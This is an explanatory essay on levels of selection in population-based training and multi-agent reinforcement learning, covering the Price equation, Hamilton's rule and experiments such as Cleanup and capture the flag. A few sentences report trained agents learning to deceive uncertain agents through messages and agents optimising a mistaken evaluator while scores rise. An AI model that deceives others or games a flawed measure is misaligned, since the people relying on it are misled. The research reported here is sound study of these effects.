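# Levels of selection in population-based training, self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning

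## Fitness, reward and social dilemmas in populations of learning agents

Some artificial intelligence programs, or agents, learn by trial and error alongside others. Researchers train a population of them at once, let them play or work together, and keep or copy the ones that score best, much as animal breeders have done for centuries. The idea has several forms. Population-based training (PBT) runs many agents in parallel and overwrites weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Evolution strategies optimise a network by testing random variations of its weights and moving towards those that score better. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. A league is a population of current and frozen agents in which different members train against different opponents.

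Evolutionary biology has extensive theory on when selection produces helpful or selfish behaviour. Much of it depends on the level of selection, which is the kind of unit (a component, an agent, a team or a population) whose differences in success cause a trait to change. Biologists have argued for decades about how often groups are such units. Applying this theory to trained agents requires a few terms from biology and machine learning, which sometimes use the same word for different things.

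### Policies and rewards

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its environment and acts on it. In the basic loop described by Murphy (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps an internal state and uses a rule, called the policy, to turn that state into an action. The environment responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, so the agent's behaviour depends on the network's weights, a large set of numbers.

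Along the way the agent receives rewards, which are also just numbers. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that the total reward goes up. For an agent that starts in state s₀ and follows policy π, the quantity to maximise is

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last time step, and E is the average over everything that chance might do. In practice the agent tries things, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward than usual more probable in similar situations. The designers write the reward. They do not write the behaviour.

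The game Cleanup is a good running example. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) put five agents at a time on a small grid with an apple field and, some distance away, a body of water. Each apple is worth one point. As waste builds up in the water, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level of waste they stop growing. An agent can leave the field to clean the water, but cleaning earns nothing. It can also "tag" another agent, which takes one point from the tagger and fifty from the victim.

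### When a population of agents is under selection

Training a single agent by reinforcement changes that agent. Selection is a different process, because it changes a population by changing which members have copies in it. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements to three, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI:

- variation: the members of the population differ in some trait;
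- heredity (Hendrycks writes "retention"): later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from;
- differential copying: members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of copies.

Genes do not appear in the list or in the Price equation, the standard formula for how a trait changes under selection. Hendrycks points out that heredity does not require literal reproduction either, since imitation or the reuse of an old design also makes new things resemble old ones.

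The population that Wang and colleagues trained meets all three conditions for selection. Its 50 agents had different network weights and different settings for how they learned. Agents passed on their weights and settings, occasionally with changes, such as a learning rate raised or lowered by 20 per cent. Agents with higher scores were copied more. Selection needs all three conditions. If the 50 agents were identical, there would be no differences to select. If every new agent started from random weights, a good score would have no effect on the next round. If the process chose which agents to copy at random, the population would drift without direction.

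Unlike most organisms, a copied agent inherits what its predecessor learned during training, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare this mathematically with Darwinian inheritance, in which behaviour stays fixed from birth. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals are rare at the outset, because they must first multiply. Lamarckian adaptation does not depend on that starting mix, since every lineage can improve by learning. Selection on trained agents may therefore work much faster than one would expect from biology, though it still needs the same three conditions.

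Hendrycks focuses mostly on selection in the marketplace, where companies copy whichever AI designs succeed and nobody sets the criteria for success. In a training run, whoever writes the scoring rule sets those criteria.

### Reward, fitness and goal

That scoring rule defines fitness: the score that decides how many copies an agent, team or component leaves in the next round of a population. It is easy to confuse with reward, and in simple set-ups the two can be the same number. Wang and colleagues kept them apart. The reward that their agents learned from had two parts, points from the game and an extra "intrinsic" term:

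total reward = game reward + intrinsic reward.

A very small neural network, the reward network, computed the intrinsic part of each agent's reward from how well each of the five players had been doing recently. An agent could therefore receive reward when another agent ate an apple. Fitness, which affected which agents made up the population, was a running average of points from the game alone over roughly the last thousand episodes. So an agent might learn to clean because cleaning led to intrinsic reward, but lose fitness because it was away from the apples.

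An agent's goal, if it has one, is distinct from both its reward and its fitness. Murphy, like most textbooks, writes that the agent's goal is to maximise the sum of rewards, which is a fine description of what the training is for but not necessarily of what the trained network steers towards. Suppose that apples are the only red objects in every training field. A policy that heads for apples and a policy that heads for anything red will earn the same reward and have the same fitness, so neither learning nor copying will favour one over the other. In a field that also contains red stones, only the second policy would head for the stones. An agent may also have nothing that should be called a goal, only habits that worked in training.

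Fitness is even further from being a goal. Hendrycks gives the case of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't intend this. Selection can produce creatures that behave as though they were maximising their fitness without representing it, and he expects the same of AI agents. Biologists routinely separate the explanation by mechanism (proximate) from the explanation by survival value (ultimate), and West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, urge everyone who writes about cooperation to do the same. The proximate explanation for why this agent cleans is that its reward network rewards cleaning, and the ultimate explanation is that reward networks of that sort left more copies than others.

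None of the three has to match what the designers wanted. Lo and Zhao analyse agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured score keeps improving.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Two small games present most of the difficulty of Cleanup and are simple enough to analyze with arithmetic. Both are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate.

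In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that evolutionary theorists mostly use, each of two players can cooperate, which gives the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, or defect, which does neither. The benefit b is larger than c. The entries below are the row player's payoffs, with the values for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
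| Defect | b (3) | 0 (0) |

Whatever the other player does, defecting is better by c. Yet two defectors get 0 each where two cooperators would have got 2.

These payoffs can serve as fitness. In a population of N agents where j cooperate and everyone meets everyone else equally often, a cooperator can meet only the other j − 1 cooperators, so its average payoff is b(j − 1)/(N − 1) − c. A defector can meet all j of them and averages bj/(N − 1). *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* derives the defector's advantage as c + b/(N − 1), which is about 1.06 with 50 agents and the numbers above. This advantage does not depend on j, so defectors are ahead by the same margin whether cooperators are common or rare, and a process that keeps copying the higher scorers will remove the cooperators. The copying therefore lowers the population's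 average score, (b − c)j/N, which falls from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does.

The public goods game extends this to a group. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in public goods games*, define it for n players who each hold some coins and either put them all into a common pool or keep them. The game multiplies the pool by a factor f and divides it equally among all n players, including those who put nothing in. If everyone holds c coins, a contributor gets back fc/n of its own contribution, so contributing has a net cost of c(1 − f/n), a figure that *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* uses as the price of cooperating. Everything depends on f:

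- if f is below 1, the pool destroys value and keeping the coins is best for everyone;
- if f lies between 1 and n, the group gains from each contribution and the contributor loses by it, which is the dilemma;
- if f is above n, a contribution pays for itself and no dilemma remains.

Cleanup belongs in the middle case, although it has no explicit f and what an agent gives up by cleaning is time collecting apples. Some versions also penalize cleaning directly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes one in which an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam.

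### Cooperation, altruism, exploitation and free-riding

Cooperation is behaviour that raises the fitness of others. West and colleagues add that selection must favour the behaviour at least partly because of that benefit. Without this condition, an elephant would count as cooperating with the dung beetles that live off its droppings. The condition matters for trained agents too, because one agent's behaviour can happen to benefit another even if training did not favour it for that reason.

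Altruism is cooperation that, on balance, lowers the actor's own fitness. West and colleagues call cooperation mutual benefit when both sides gain. They require the altruist's loss to be measured over its whole lifetime, so an agent that cleans now and later eats enough extra apples to make up for it is not an altruist. The act must also lower the actor's fitness in absolute terms, not just relative to its partner's.

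Their own example shows why the second detail matters. Two individuals start with a fitness of 1. One gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce a benefit of 3, which the pair share equally. The cooperator ends with 1.5 and its partner, which did nothing, with 2.5. Some writers call such behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the cooperator does worse than its partner. But it still does better than if it had done nothing, and better than individuals in pairs where nobody cooperates, since in both cases fitness stays at 1. A training method that ranks agents across the population can therefore reward such a cooperator, while one that overwrites the loser of each pair with a copy of the winner would eliminate it.

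Exploitation is gain at the expense of others, which West and colleagues call selfishness, whatever the motive. Free-riding is the passive form, in which an agent shares in what others' cooperation produces but contributes less than its part or nothing at all. The agent that stays in the apple field while others clean is a free-rider. Exploitation can also be more active. Orzan and colleagues trained reinforcement learners that could send each other messages, where some knew the multiplication factor and others were unsure of it. The informed agents learned to profit by using messages to deceive the uncertain ones.

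### Copying the best agent or the best team

Suppose ten agents play the public goods game in two teams of five. Each agent holds one coin and f is 3. Team A has four contributors and one free-rider, and Team B has one contributor and four free-riders.

| | Each contributor | Each free-rider | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Team B | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 |

If the training process copies the best-scoring agent, it picks the free-rider in Team A. Fill the next round with its copies and nobody contributes, everyone keeps their one coin, and each team's total falls to 5. If instead the process copies the best-scoring team, it picks Team A as a whole, and the share of contributors rises from five in ten to eight in ten. The agents, the game and the scores are the same in both cases. Only the unit of copying has changed. (The free-rider in Team A travels along with its team,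 and once all the teams are alike, comparing them will not remove it.)

Wang and colleagues ran something close to this comparison with learning agents. With PBT and no intrinsic reward, the five players' combined score in Cleanup settled at zero. Giving each agent its own reward network, and copying that network according to the agent's own points, did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, a companion game where agents can strip a field of apples faster than it regrows. The networks tended to evolve to reward selfish behavior. The researchers then gave all five players in an episode the same reward network. They copied reward networks according to the group's total points, but still copied each policy network according to its own agent's points. Scores rose to about the level of an earlier method with hand-designed social preferences.

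This result may not be due to the group score alone, because the shared network changed two things at once. It changed the score that decided which agents were copied, and it made the five players alike in the component that determined how much weight they gave one another's rewards. Another condition in the same study suggests that similarity itself matters. The researchers ranked agents by how much they had recently cleaned and grouped those of similar rank, but copied agents according to their individual points. Cleanup scores were again very high when agents had individual reward networks, but the same matching did not help agents without reward networks. Helpful agents that mostly meet other helpful agents get back much of what they give, an effect that Hamilton's rule expresses as a condition on costs, benefits and relatedness.

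## What a level of selection is, and how to measure it

Biologists use the Price equation to measure how much of a change in a trait comes from competition between groups and how much from competition within them. George Price published the equation in 1970, and he and the biologist William Hamilton soon extended it to groups.

### The Price equation

Each agent in a population has a trait, written z, and a fitness, written w. The trait can be any number, such as 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, or the fraction of its time that an agent spends cleaning. Fitness here is the number of copies the agent leaves in the next round. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes the equation as

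w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

On the left is the change in the average trait over one round, Δz̄, multiplied by the average fitness, w̄. The right side has two terms:

- Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, is the part due to selection. To calculate it, take each agent's distance from the average in fitness, multiply it by the agent's distance from the average in the trait, and average the results. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies.
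- E(w Δz) is the part due to transmission. Δz is the difference between an agent and its copies, and agents with more copies weigh more in the average.

In the proof, agent i leaves wᵢ copies, each with the trait zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new average trait, multiplied by w̄, is therefore E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting w̄z̄, the old average multiplied by w̄, gives the equation, because E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z. The equation holds for any population in which one can trace copies back to their originals.

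In a training run, the transmission term includes random changes that the algorithm makes to an agent's weights or settings as it copies them, and whatever the copy learns before the next measurement.

To bring in teams, treat each team as if it were a single individual. Its trait, Z, is the average trait of its members, and its fitness, W, is their average fitness. The covariance of W and Z across teams is then the change due to selection between teams. Everything that happens inside a team has moved into the transmission term, but a team is itself a small population, so the Price equation applies there too. With teams of equal size, the result is

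w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + average over teams of Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz),

which is selection between teams, selection within teams, and transmission. One can repeat the step for components inside an agent, or for teams inside several separate populations.

A trait is under selection at the team level to the extent that fitness differences between teams change its average, and at the individual level to the extent that fitness differences between teammates do. Frank points out that the arithmetic works for any grouping, including those with no biological meaning. For example, one could sort agents alphabetically, call every four of them a team, and get a between-team term. The terms are worth calculating only for groups of agents that affect one another's scores or that the algorithm copies together.

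### A worked example

Suppose there are two teams of four, with three cooperators in Team A and one in Team B. Each member starts with a fitness of 2. A cooperator loses 1 unit of fitness and produces k units, which are split equally among all four members of its team, including itself, so each gets k/4. Members are copied exactly, so the transmission term is zero. A fractional number of copies is an average over many runs.

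With k = 3, the fitness values are as follows.

| | Cooperators before | Each cooperator | Each defector | Team average | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75% | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 69.6% |
| Team B | 25% | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 17.5% |

The average fitness is 3. Each team's share of cooperators differs from the overall average of 0.5 by 0.25, and its fitness differs from the average by 0.5. The covariance between teams is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing by the average fitness gives a between-team term of +0.042.

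Within each team, a cooperator's fitness is 1 lower than a defector's. The covariance is this difference, −1, times the variance of the trait within the team, which is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in both cases. Dividing −0.1875 by 3 gives a within-team term of −0.063. Adding the between-team term gives a total of −0.021, so cooperators fall from 50% to 47.9% of the population.

With k = 5, the team averages are 5 and 3, and the average fitness is 4. The between-team term rises to +0.063, and the within-team term shrinks to −0.047 because the 1 unit of fitness that each cooperator gives up is now smaller relative to the average. Cooperators rise to 51.6% of the population, but their share still falls within each team, from 75% to 71.3% in Team A and from 25% to 18.8% in Team B. Their overall share grows only because Team A, where most of them are, leaves more copies than Team B.

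The threshold is k = 4. A team's average fitness is 2 + (k − 1)Z, so selection between teams favors cooperation with a strength of k − 1, while selection within teams opposes it with a strength of 1. Each effect is proportional to its strength times the variance at that level. The trait's total variance is 0.25, of which a quarter (0.0625) lies between teams and three quarters lie within them. The two effects balance when (k − 1) × ¼ = 1 × ¾, which gives k = 4.

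### The same threshold from Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, gives the same answer. Frank shows that the between-team share of the variance is a form of relatedness, r. It is the correlation between members of a team when each agent counts as one of its own teammates. A cooperator gives up 1 and its team gains k, so c = 1 and b = k. With a relatedness of ¼, the rule becomes k/4 > 1, or k > 4. The multilevel condition (k − 1)r > 1 − r simplifies to Hamilton's condition, kr > 1.

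Counting an agent as its own teammate makes a large difference in a team of four, because a cooperator receives a quarter of what it produces. Relatedness between different agents leaves out this share. The three cooperators in Team A each have two cooperators among their three teammates, and the cooperator in Team B has none, so on average half of a cooperator's teammates are cooperators. The same is true of a defector's teammates. Relatedness between different agents is therefore zero, and cooperation can spread only if a cooperator gets back more than it contributes. This happens when k/4 is greater than 1, at which point the public goods game is no longer a dilemma.

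The cooperators that spread at k = 5 are therefore not altruists by West and colleagues' definition, even though they do worse than the defectors on their own team. Teams filled at random from a large population differ about this much by chance (on average, 1/n of the variance lies between teams of n), so a positive between-team term is poor evidence that selection favours altruism.

Altruism can spread only when teams differ in their number of cooperators by more than chance. Suppose four teams have 4, 3, 1 and 0 cooperators. Half the agents still cooperate, but 62.5% of the variance now lies between teams, relatedness between different teammates is 0.5, and the threshold falls to k = 1.6. At k = 3, which was previously too low, the between-team term is now +0.104 and the within-team term is −0.031. Cooperators rise from 50% to 57.3%, although each gets back only 0.75 of the 1 it contributes.

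Factors other than variance also affect the balance between selection within groups and between them. Frank notes that if limited space or resources hold every group to roughly the same output, little selection occurs between groups and selection within them dominates. The same happens in a training run if each team gets the same number of places in the next round. Running many rounds of selection among teammates for each comparison of teams also favours whatever wins inside teams. Akdeniz and van Veelen show in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that when teams compete mainly with similar neighbours, part of the benefit of being a cooperative team cancels out.

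### Two meanings of group fitness

In the worked example, a team's fitness is the average number of copies its members leave, and the next round may shuffle all those copies into new teams. One could instead count how many daughter teams a team leaves. *Multi-Level Selection in Biology* (Ellis, 2013) summarises a 2006 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who separates two processes along these lines. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the average output of its members, and the question is which kinds of individual become more common. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it leaves, and the question is which kinds of group become more common.

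The choice can reverse the result. If the trainer in the two-team example with k = 3 copies whole teams in proportion to their average fitness, 3.5 to 2.5, defectors can no longer leave more copies than their teammates. The within-team term disappears, leaving only the between-team term of +0.042. Cooperators then rise to 54.2%, whereas they fell to 47.9% when each agent left copies according to its own fitness.

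Biologists disagree about whether MLS1 and MLS2 are always separate processes. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews work that questions this separation, but keeps the distinction because it makes clear what is changing and whose fitness counts. The distinction is practical for training runs because the copying code has to specify what it copies. A single run can also select different parts of an agent at different levels, as Wang and colleagues did with policy networks and shared reward networks.

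### A team that wins because of one strong member

Now consider a team that beats another only because one of its members is very good. Is that selection at the team level?

Suppose again that eight agents are split into two teams of four, but now they neither cooperate nor interfere with each other. One agent in Team A is strong and scores 6, while the other seven agents score 2 each. If each agent leaves as many copies as it scores, the strong type grows from 12.5% to 30% of the population, a change of +0.175. Team A's average score is 3 and Team B's is 2, so the Price equation assigns +0.025 of this change to its between-team term, even though no agent's fitness depends on its team. Biologists call such a term a cross-level by-product, because selection on individuals makes the groups differ in a way that looks like selection on groups. For this reason, *The Group-Level Consequences of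 Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, uses contextual analysis instead of the Price equation.

Contextual analysis is a regression that predicts an individual's fitness from its own trait and its group's trait together:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + error.

Here β₁ is the effect of an agent's own trait with the team's average held fixed, and β₂ is the effect of the team's average with the agent's own trait held fixed. Group selection occurs if β₂ is not zero. In the strong-member case the regression fits perfectly with w = 2 + 4z, so β₂ is zero and the by-product disappears. In the cooperation example the regression gives w = 2 − z + kZ, so β₁ is minus the cost in Hamilton's rule and β₂ is the benefit, which here goes to the team.

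The table compares the two methods, using k = 3 for the cooperation example. It also includes two other ways of copying the strong agent and its team. One copies whole teams in proportion to their average score, and the other gives each team eight places to divide among its members in proportion to their scores.

| | Price: between teams | Price: within teams | Contextual: team's trait | Contextual: own trait | Total change |
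|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | +0.042 | −0.063 | +0.063 | −0.083 | −0.021 |
| Strong member, agents copied by own score | +0.025 | +0.150 | 0 | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| Strong member, whole teams copied | +0.025 | 0 | +0.025 | 0 | +0.025 |
| Strong member, eight places per team | 0 | +0.125 | −0.021 | +0.146 | +0.125 |

The two methods always give the same total but often divide it differently. The last row shows a weakness of contextual analysis. Each team leaves exactly eight copies, so the teams do not differ in fitness, yet the regression gives a team effect because the strong agent takes places from its teammates and an ordinary agent is better off in Team B. *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (Okasha, 2004) compared three methods, including these two, and found none wholly satisfactory. One of them detects group selection when only individual traits affect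 fitness, and the others can detect it when groups have equal fitness. *Identifying causes of social evolution*, a draft by Thies and Watson (2019), also describes the Price equation and contextual analysis as inconsistent with each other.

A reasonable test for trained agents requires both that the teams differ in fitness and that an agent's team affect how many copies the agent leaves, beyond the effect of its own trait. In the strong-member case, only whole-team copying meets both conditions. A trainer can also check the second condition by moving the strong agent to Team B and repeating the round. If agents leave copies according to their own scores, the strong agent leaves six copies on either team and its teammates leave two.

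When whole teams are copied, a team that wins because of one member is still under selection at the team level, even if its members don't work well together. Ellis distinguishes group advantages that are just the sum of individual ones, such as a herd of fast buffalo, from those that exist only because the group acts together, such as a defensive ring against lions. Copying by team score rewards both, but it spreads an individual skill slowly. The strong type gains only a seventh as much as it does when agents are copied by their own scores, because three ordinary teammates are copied along with it.

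### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have argued about group selection for over sixty years. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards used it to explain a wide range of animal behaviour, including restraint in breeding that keeps a population from outgrowing its resources. In the mid-1960s George Williams argued that selection among individuals could explain most of the supposed group adaptations more simply. John Maynard Smith's models from the same period suggested that group selection needs special conditions, such as small groups, little migration, and the extinction or reproduction of whole groups. Otherwise selfish individuals spread within groups faster than altruistic groups can replace selfish groups. Hamilton's theory of kin selection explained much altruism as help to relatives that carry the same genes. By the 1970s many biologists considered group selection weak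 or unnecessary.

Starting in 1975, David Sloan Wilson, later joined by the philosopher Elliott Sober, revived group selection without the older idea that animals act for the good of the species. They argued that selection can act on several levels at once, and that even temporary groups matter if their members affect one another's fitness. The worked example above is a model of this kind.

Many biologists now regard this theory and kin selection as two descriptions of the same process. This theory adds up effects within and between groups, while kin selection adds up effects on the actor and its relatives. Both require similar individuals to tend to interact with each other. Defenders of the kin selection approach, such as Gardner and Grafen (2009), acknowledge that group selection can favour a behaviour that puts an individual at a disadvantage within its group if the group gains enough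 in competition with others. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept the formal equivalence, but a growing number dissent.

The argument resumed in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that inclusive fitness, the quantity Hamilton's theory uses to add up an individual's effects on itself and its relatives, had serious shortcomings as an explanation of social behaviour. The next year 137 biologists replied that the three had misunderstood the theory and misrepresented the evidence. They disagreed partly because people meant different things by Hamilton's rule. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes several versions, including a general one that is always true and an approximate one that assumes weak selection, so an objection to one version may not apply to another.

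The most recent survey found more agreement than the quarrel suggests. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of models of group selection and related topics, of which 68 discussed equivalence. Twelve of these affirmed it without qualification and only three rejected it. The other 53 accepted it with limits, for instance by saying that it holds in some models and not others, or that two formulas can agree without describing the same causes. (One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts deserve some caution.)

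Because the two methods are equivalent, they should predict the same change in a training run when they start from the same assumptions. The multilevel method is often easier to use because the designer decides what to copy. With either method, the designer still has to check the copying rule, because a between-team term can be a by-product.

### Does the equation explain anything?

The Price equation is true whatever happens, which some critics see as a serious limitation. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that Price himself told Hamilton in August 1973 that it was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. The covariance in the worked example illustrates his point because it is the product of a cost, which belongs to the behaviour, and a variance, which belongs to the particular population.

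In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, the economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025) makes the objection more precise. He created 27,500 artificial parents whose fitness depended on the square of a trait, with no linear effect. He then fitted a straight line, as the usual regression form of the Price equation does, and got a slope of 0.984. The equation still balanced exactly, but the slope did not measure the trait's linear effect, which was zero, and it would change with the mix of parents. Van Veelen therefore recommends first choosing a model of fitness by ordinary statistical tests, then using the versions of the Price equation and Hamilton's rule that match it.

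This problem does not arise in the worked example, because fitness there is linear in the number of cooperators. In Cleanup, the value of one more cleaner depends on how many others are cleaning, so a benefit b measured in one population of agents may not carry over to another.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that the equation's main use is as a general theory of selection, not as a predictor. Van Veelen's version does not predict either. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his paper, notes that one has to know the outcome of selection before applying his version. It seems right not to treat the equation as a predictor in machine learning either. With a log of which agents left which copies, one can use it to measure how much of a past change came from each level. Predicting the next round requires a model of how behaviour affects scores.

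### The Price equation and learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies the equation to machine learning directly. He replaces the trait z with θ, the parameters of a learning system, such as a network's weights, and rewrites the change in their average as

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ.

The term f, which Frank calls the force, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. M describes how far a force in each direction moves the parameters. In a population of networks, M is the covariance matrix of their weights, so selection cannot change a weight that is the same in every network. The bias b covers parameter changes that do not come from selection, such as the momentum that some algorithms add to each step, and ξ is random noise.

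If the population shrinks to a single network, the slope across the population becomes an ordinary gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves performance fastest. The same formula then describes gradient descent, Adam (a widely used variant) and Bayesian updating. Frank says this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It puts learning and selection into one notation but does not predict whether agents will cooperate.

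Levels of selection matter when learning happens inside units that also compete. Frank separates learning that a unit's copies inherit from learning that they do not. His example of learning that is not inherited is a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings counts as a success. During its life, an individual tries random changes to its string. If it finds the target, it leaves more copies, but they inherit the original string. Learning still helps, because individuals whose inherited strings are close to the target are more likely to find it. Selection can therefore improve the population step by step, whereas without learning only the target string would have an advantage.

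When copies inherit what an agent learned, as in Wang and colleagues' population, learning changes the average trait directly. In this case, Frank treats each agent as a group. The agent's learning steps are the change within the group, and cloning a strong agent over a weak one is selection between groups. He describes some single-network methods in the same way. In the look-ahead optimiser, for example, a fast inner loop trains the weights and a slow outer loop moves a stored copy towards the result. These methods have no teams and no conflict of interest, so a "between-group" term in this notation is not evidence of team selection.

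The notation is still useful where learning and copying have opposite effects. In Cleanup, agents that learn to clean raise the average amount of cleaning through the transmission term, while copying agents according to their individual points lowers it through the selection term. Whether cleaning becomes more common depends on which term is larger, and so partly on how long agents learn between rounds of copying.

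## Population-based training and evolution strategies

Population-based training (PBT) keeps its agents for a whole training run, during which each agent learns. An evolution strategy creates variants of one network, tests each one once, combines their scores into a single update to the network, and discards the variants. The level at which each method selects depends on what it scores and what it copies.

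### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed the method for a practical problem. How well a network learns depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, and the best settings are hard to know in advance. Researchers can start many runs with different settings and keep the best, which wastes most of the computation. They can also do one run after another and adjust the settings each time, which is slow. PBT starts many runs in parallel and lets them share their progress. Each agent repeats four steps:

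1. **Train.** The agent learns in the usual way with its own settings. In the game experiments this lasted between 1 and 10 million time steps.
2. **Compare.** The algorithm averages the agent's scores over its last ten episodes and ranks it against the rest of the population.
3. **Overwrite.** An agent in the bottom 20 per cent picks a random agent from the top 20 per cent and replaces its own weights and settings with that agent's.
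4. **Perturb.** The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and the agent goes back to training from the copied weights.

Both weights and settings vary in the population. Settings change at random in the fourth step, while weights change only through learning. The overwritten agent gets both from its new parent, so it inherits everything that parent has learned. On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game levels, copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. With the full method, the best of 40 agents averaged 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent for the best of 40 separate runs with random settings.

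A small demonstration in the same paper shows how much copying can add. Two workers try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but one can improve only x and the other only y. Alone, each gets stuck at a value of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the better one's x and y every four steps and slightly changes its own search direction, they reach the maximum. Most of the gain comes from the copying. The algorithm scores each worker separately, but neither could have reached the maximum alone.

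Fitness can also be a measure that the network does not learn from directly. In a translation experiment, PBT compared networks by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that ordinary training usually cannot optimize directly.

When agents inherit weights and settings together, a setting can spread just because it happened to be in an agent with good weights. Biologists call this hitchhiking. In the Price equation, it appears as selection on the setting, because agents with the setting left more copies. Finding out whether the setting itself helped would require repeating the run from new random starts.

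PBT also judges agents by their current performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that this greediness can make performance later in training worse than with a good hand-tuned schedule. An agent whose settings help only after several comparisons may be replaced before then. The same problem would affect helpful behaviour whose benefits appear late. Small populations make this problem worse. With ten agents or fewer, Jaderberg and colleagues got more variable and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

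In these experiments every agent trained on its own task, so no agent affected another's score. PBT scored and copied agents individually, which is the simplest form of individual-level selection. The level of selection is harder to identify when agents play together.

### The capture-the-flag agents

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of agents to play capture the flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two compete, and a team scores by carrying the other team's flag to its own base while its own flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The maps changed from game to game, and the agents received only the screen image and their game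 points.

A win or a loss comes once in 4,500 actions, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, with one number for each of thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, a teammate's capture or an opponent's capture. The numbers started out positive for good events and negative for bad ones, but their sizes were random and differed between agents by a factor of up to 100.

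Training had two loops:

- inner loop: change the weights to raise E[ w(e₀) + γw(e₁) + γ²w(e₂) + … ];
- outer loop: change w and the other settings to raise P(the agent's team wins).

Here eₜ is what happens at time t, w(eₜ) is the agent's internal reward for it, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The inner loop used reinforcement learning, and the outer loop used PBT. In capture the flag, fitness depended on team results. Wang and colleagues later separated reward from fitness in a similar way in Cleanup, but they chose which policies to copy based on each agent's own points.

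The population had 30 agents. For each game, the algorithm drew one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength to the first. This preference followed a bell curve centred on an even match, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of beating the first was about seven times as likely to be drawn as one with an 83 per cent chance. The algorithm then split the four into two teams at random, so each agent's teammates kept changing. Each agent played about 450,000 games.

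From time to time the algorithm compared an agent with another drawn at random by estimating how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. If the difference was large enough, the algorithm copied the stronger agent's weights, internal rewards and settings to the weaker one. The paper gives a threshold of 70 per cent, but it is unclear which agent's chance of winning this refers to. Each inherited reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

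The trained agents beat experienced human players. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. After twelve hours of practice against a fixed pair of agents, two professional game testers won only 25 per cent of games. The agents' advantage came partly from faster reflexes, since they responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds and humans in 559. The agents also tagged more accurately, but they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

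A test without opponents gives better evidence of teamwork. Two copies of the same agent fetched flags together on new maps, a task they had not trained on. Agents from a PBT run that used the game's standard points as rewards fetched 14 flags per match. Replacing those points with evolved internal rewards, with no other changes, raised this to 23. Agents that also had a network working on two time scales fetched 37. Some of the improvement may come from better navigation, because pairs that find their way faster also fetch more flags.

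The internal rewards changed sensibly during training. Agents began with a large reward for picking up the flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag roughly doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end.

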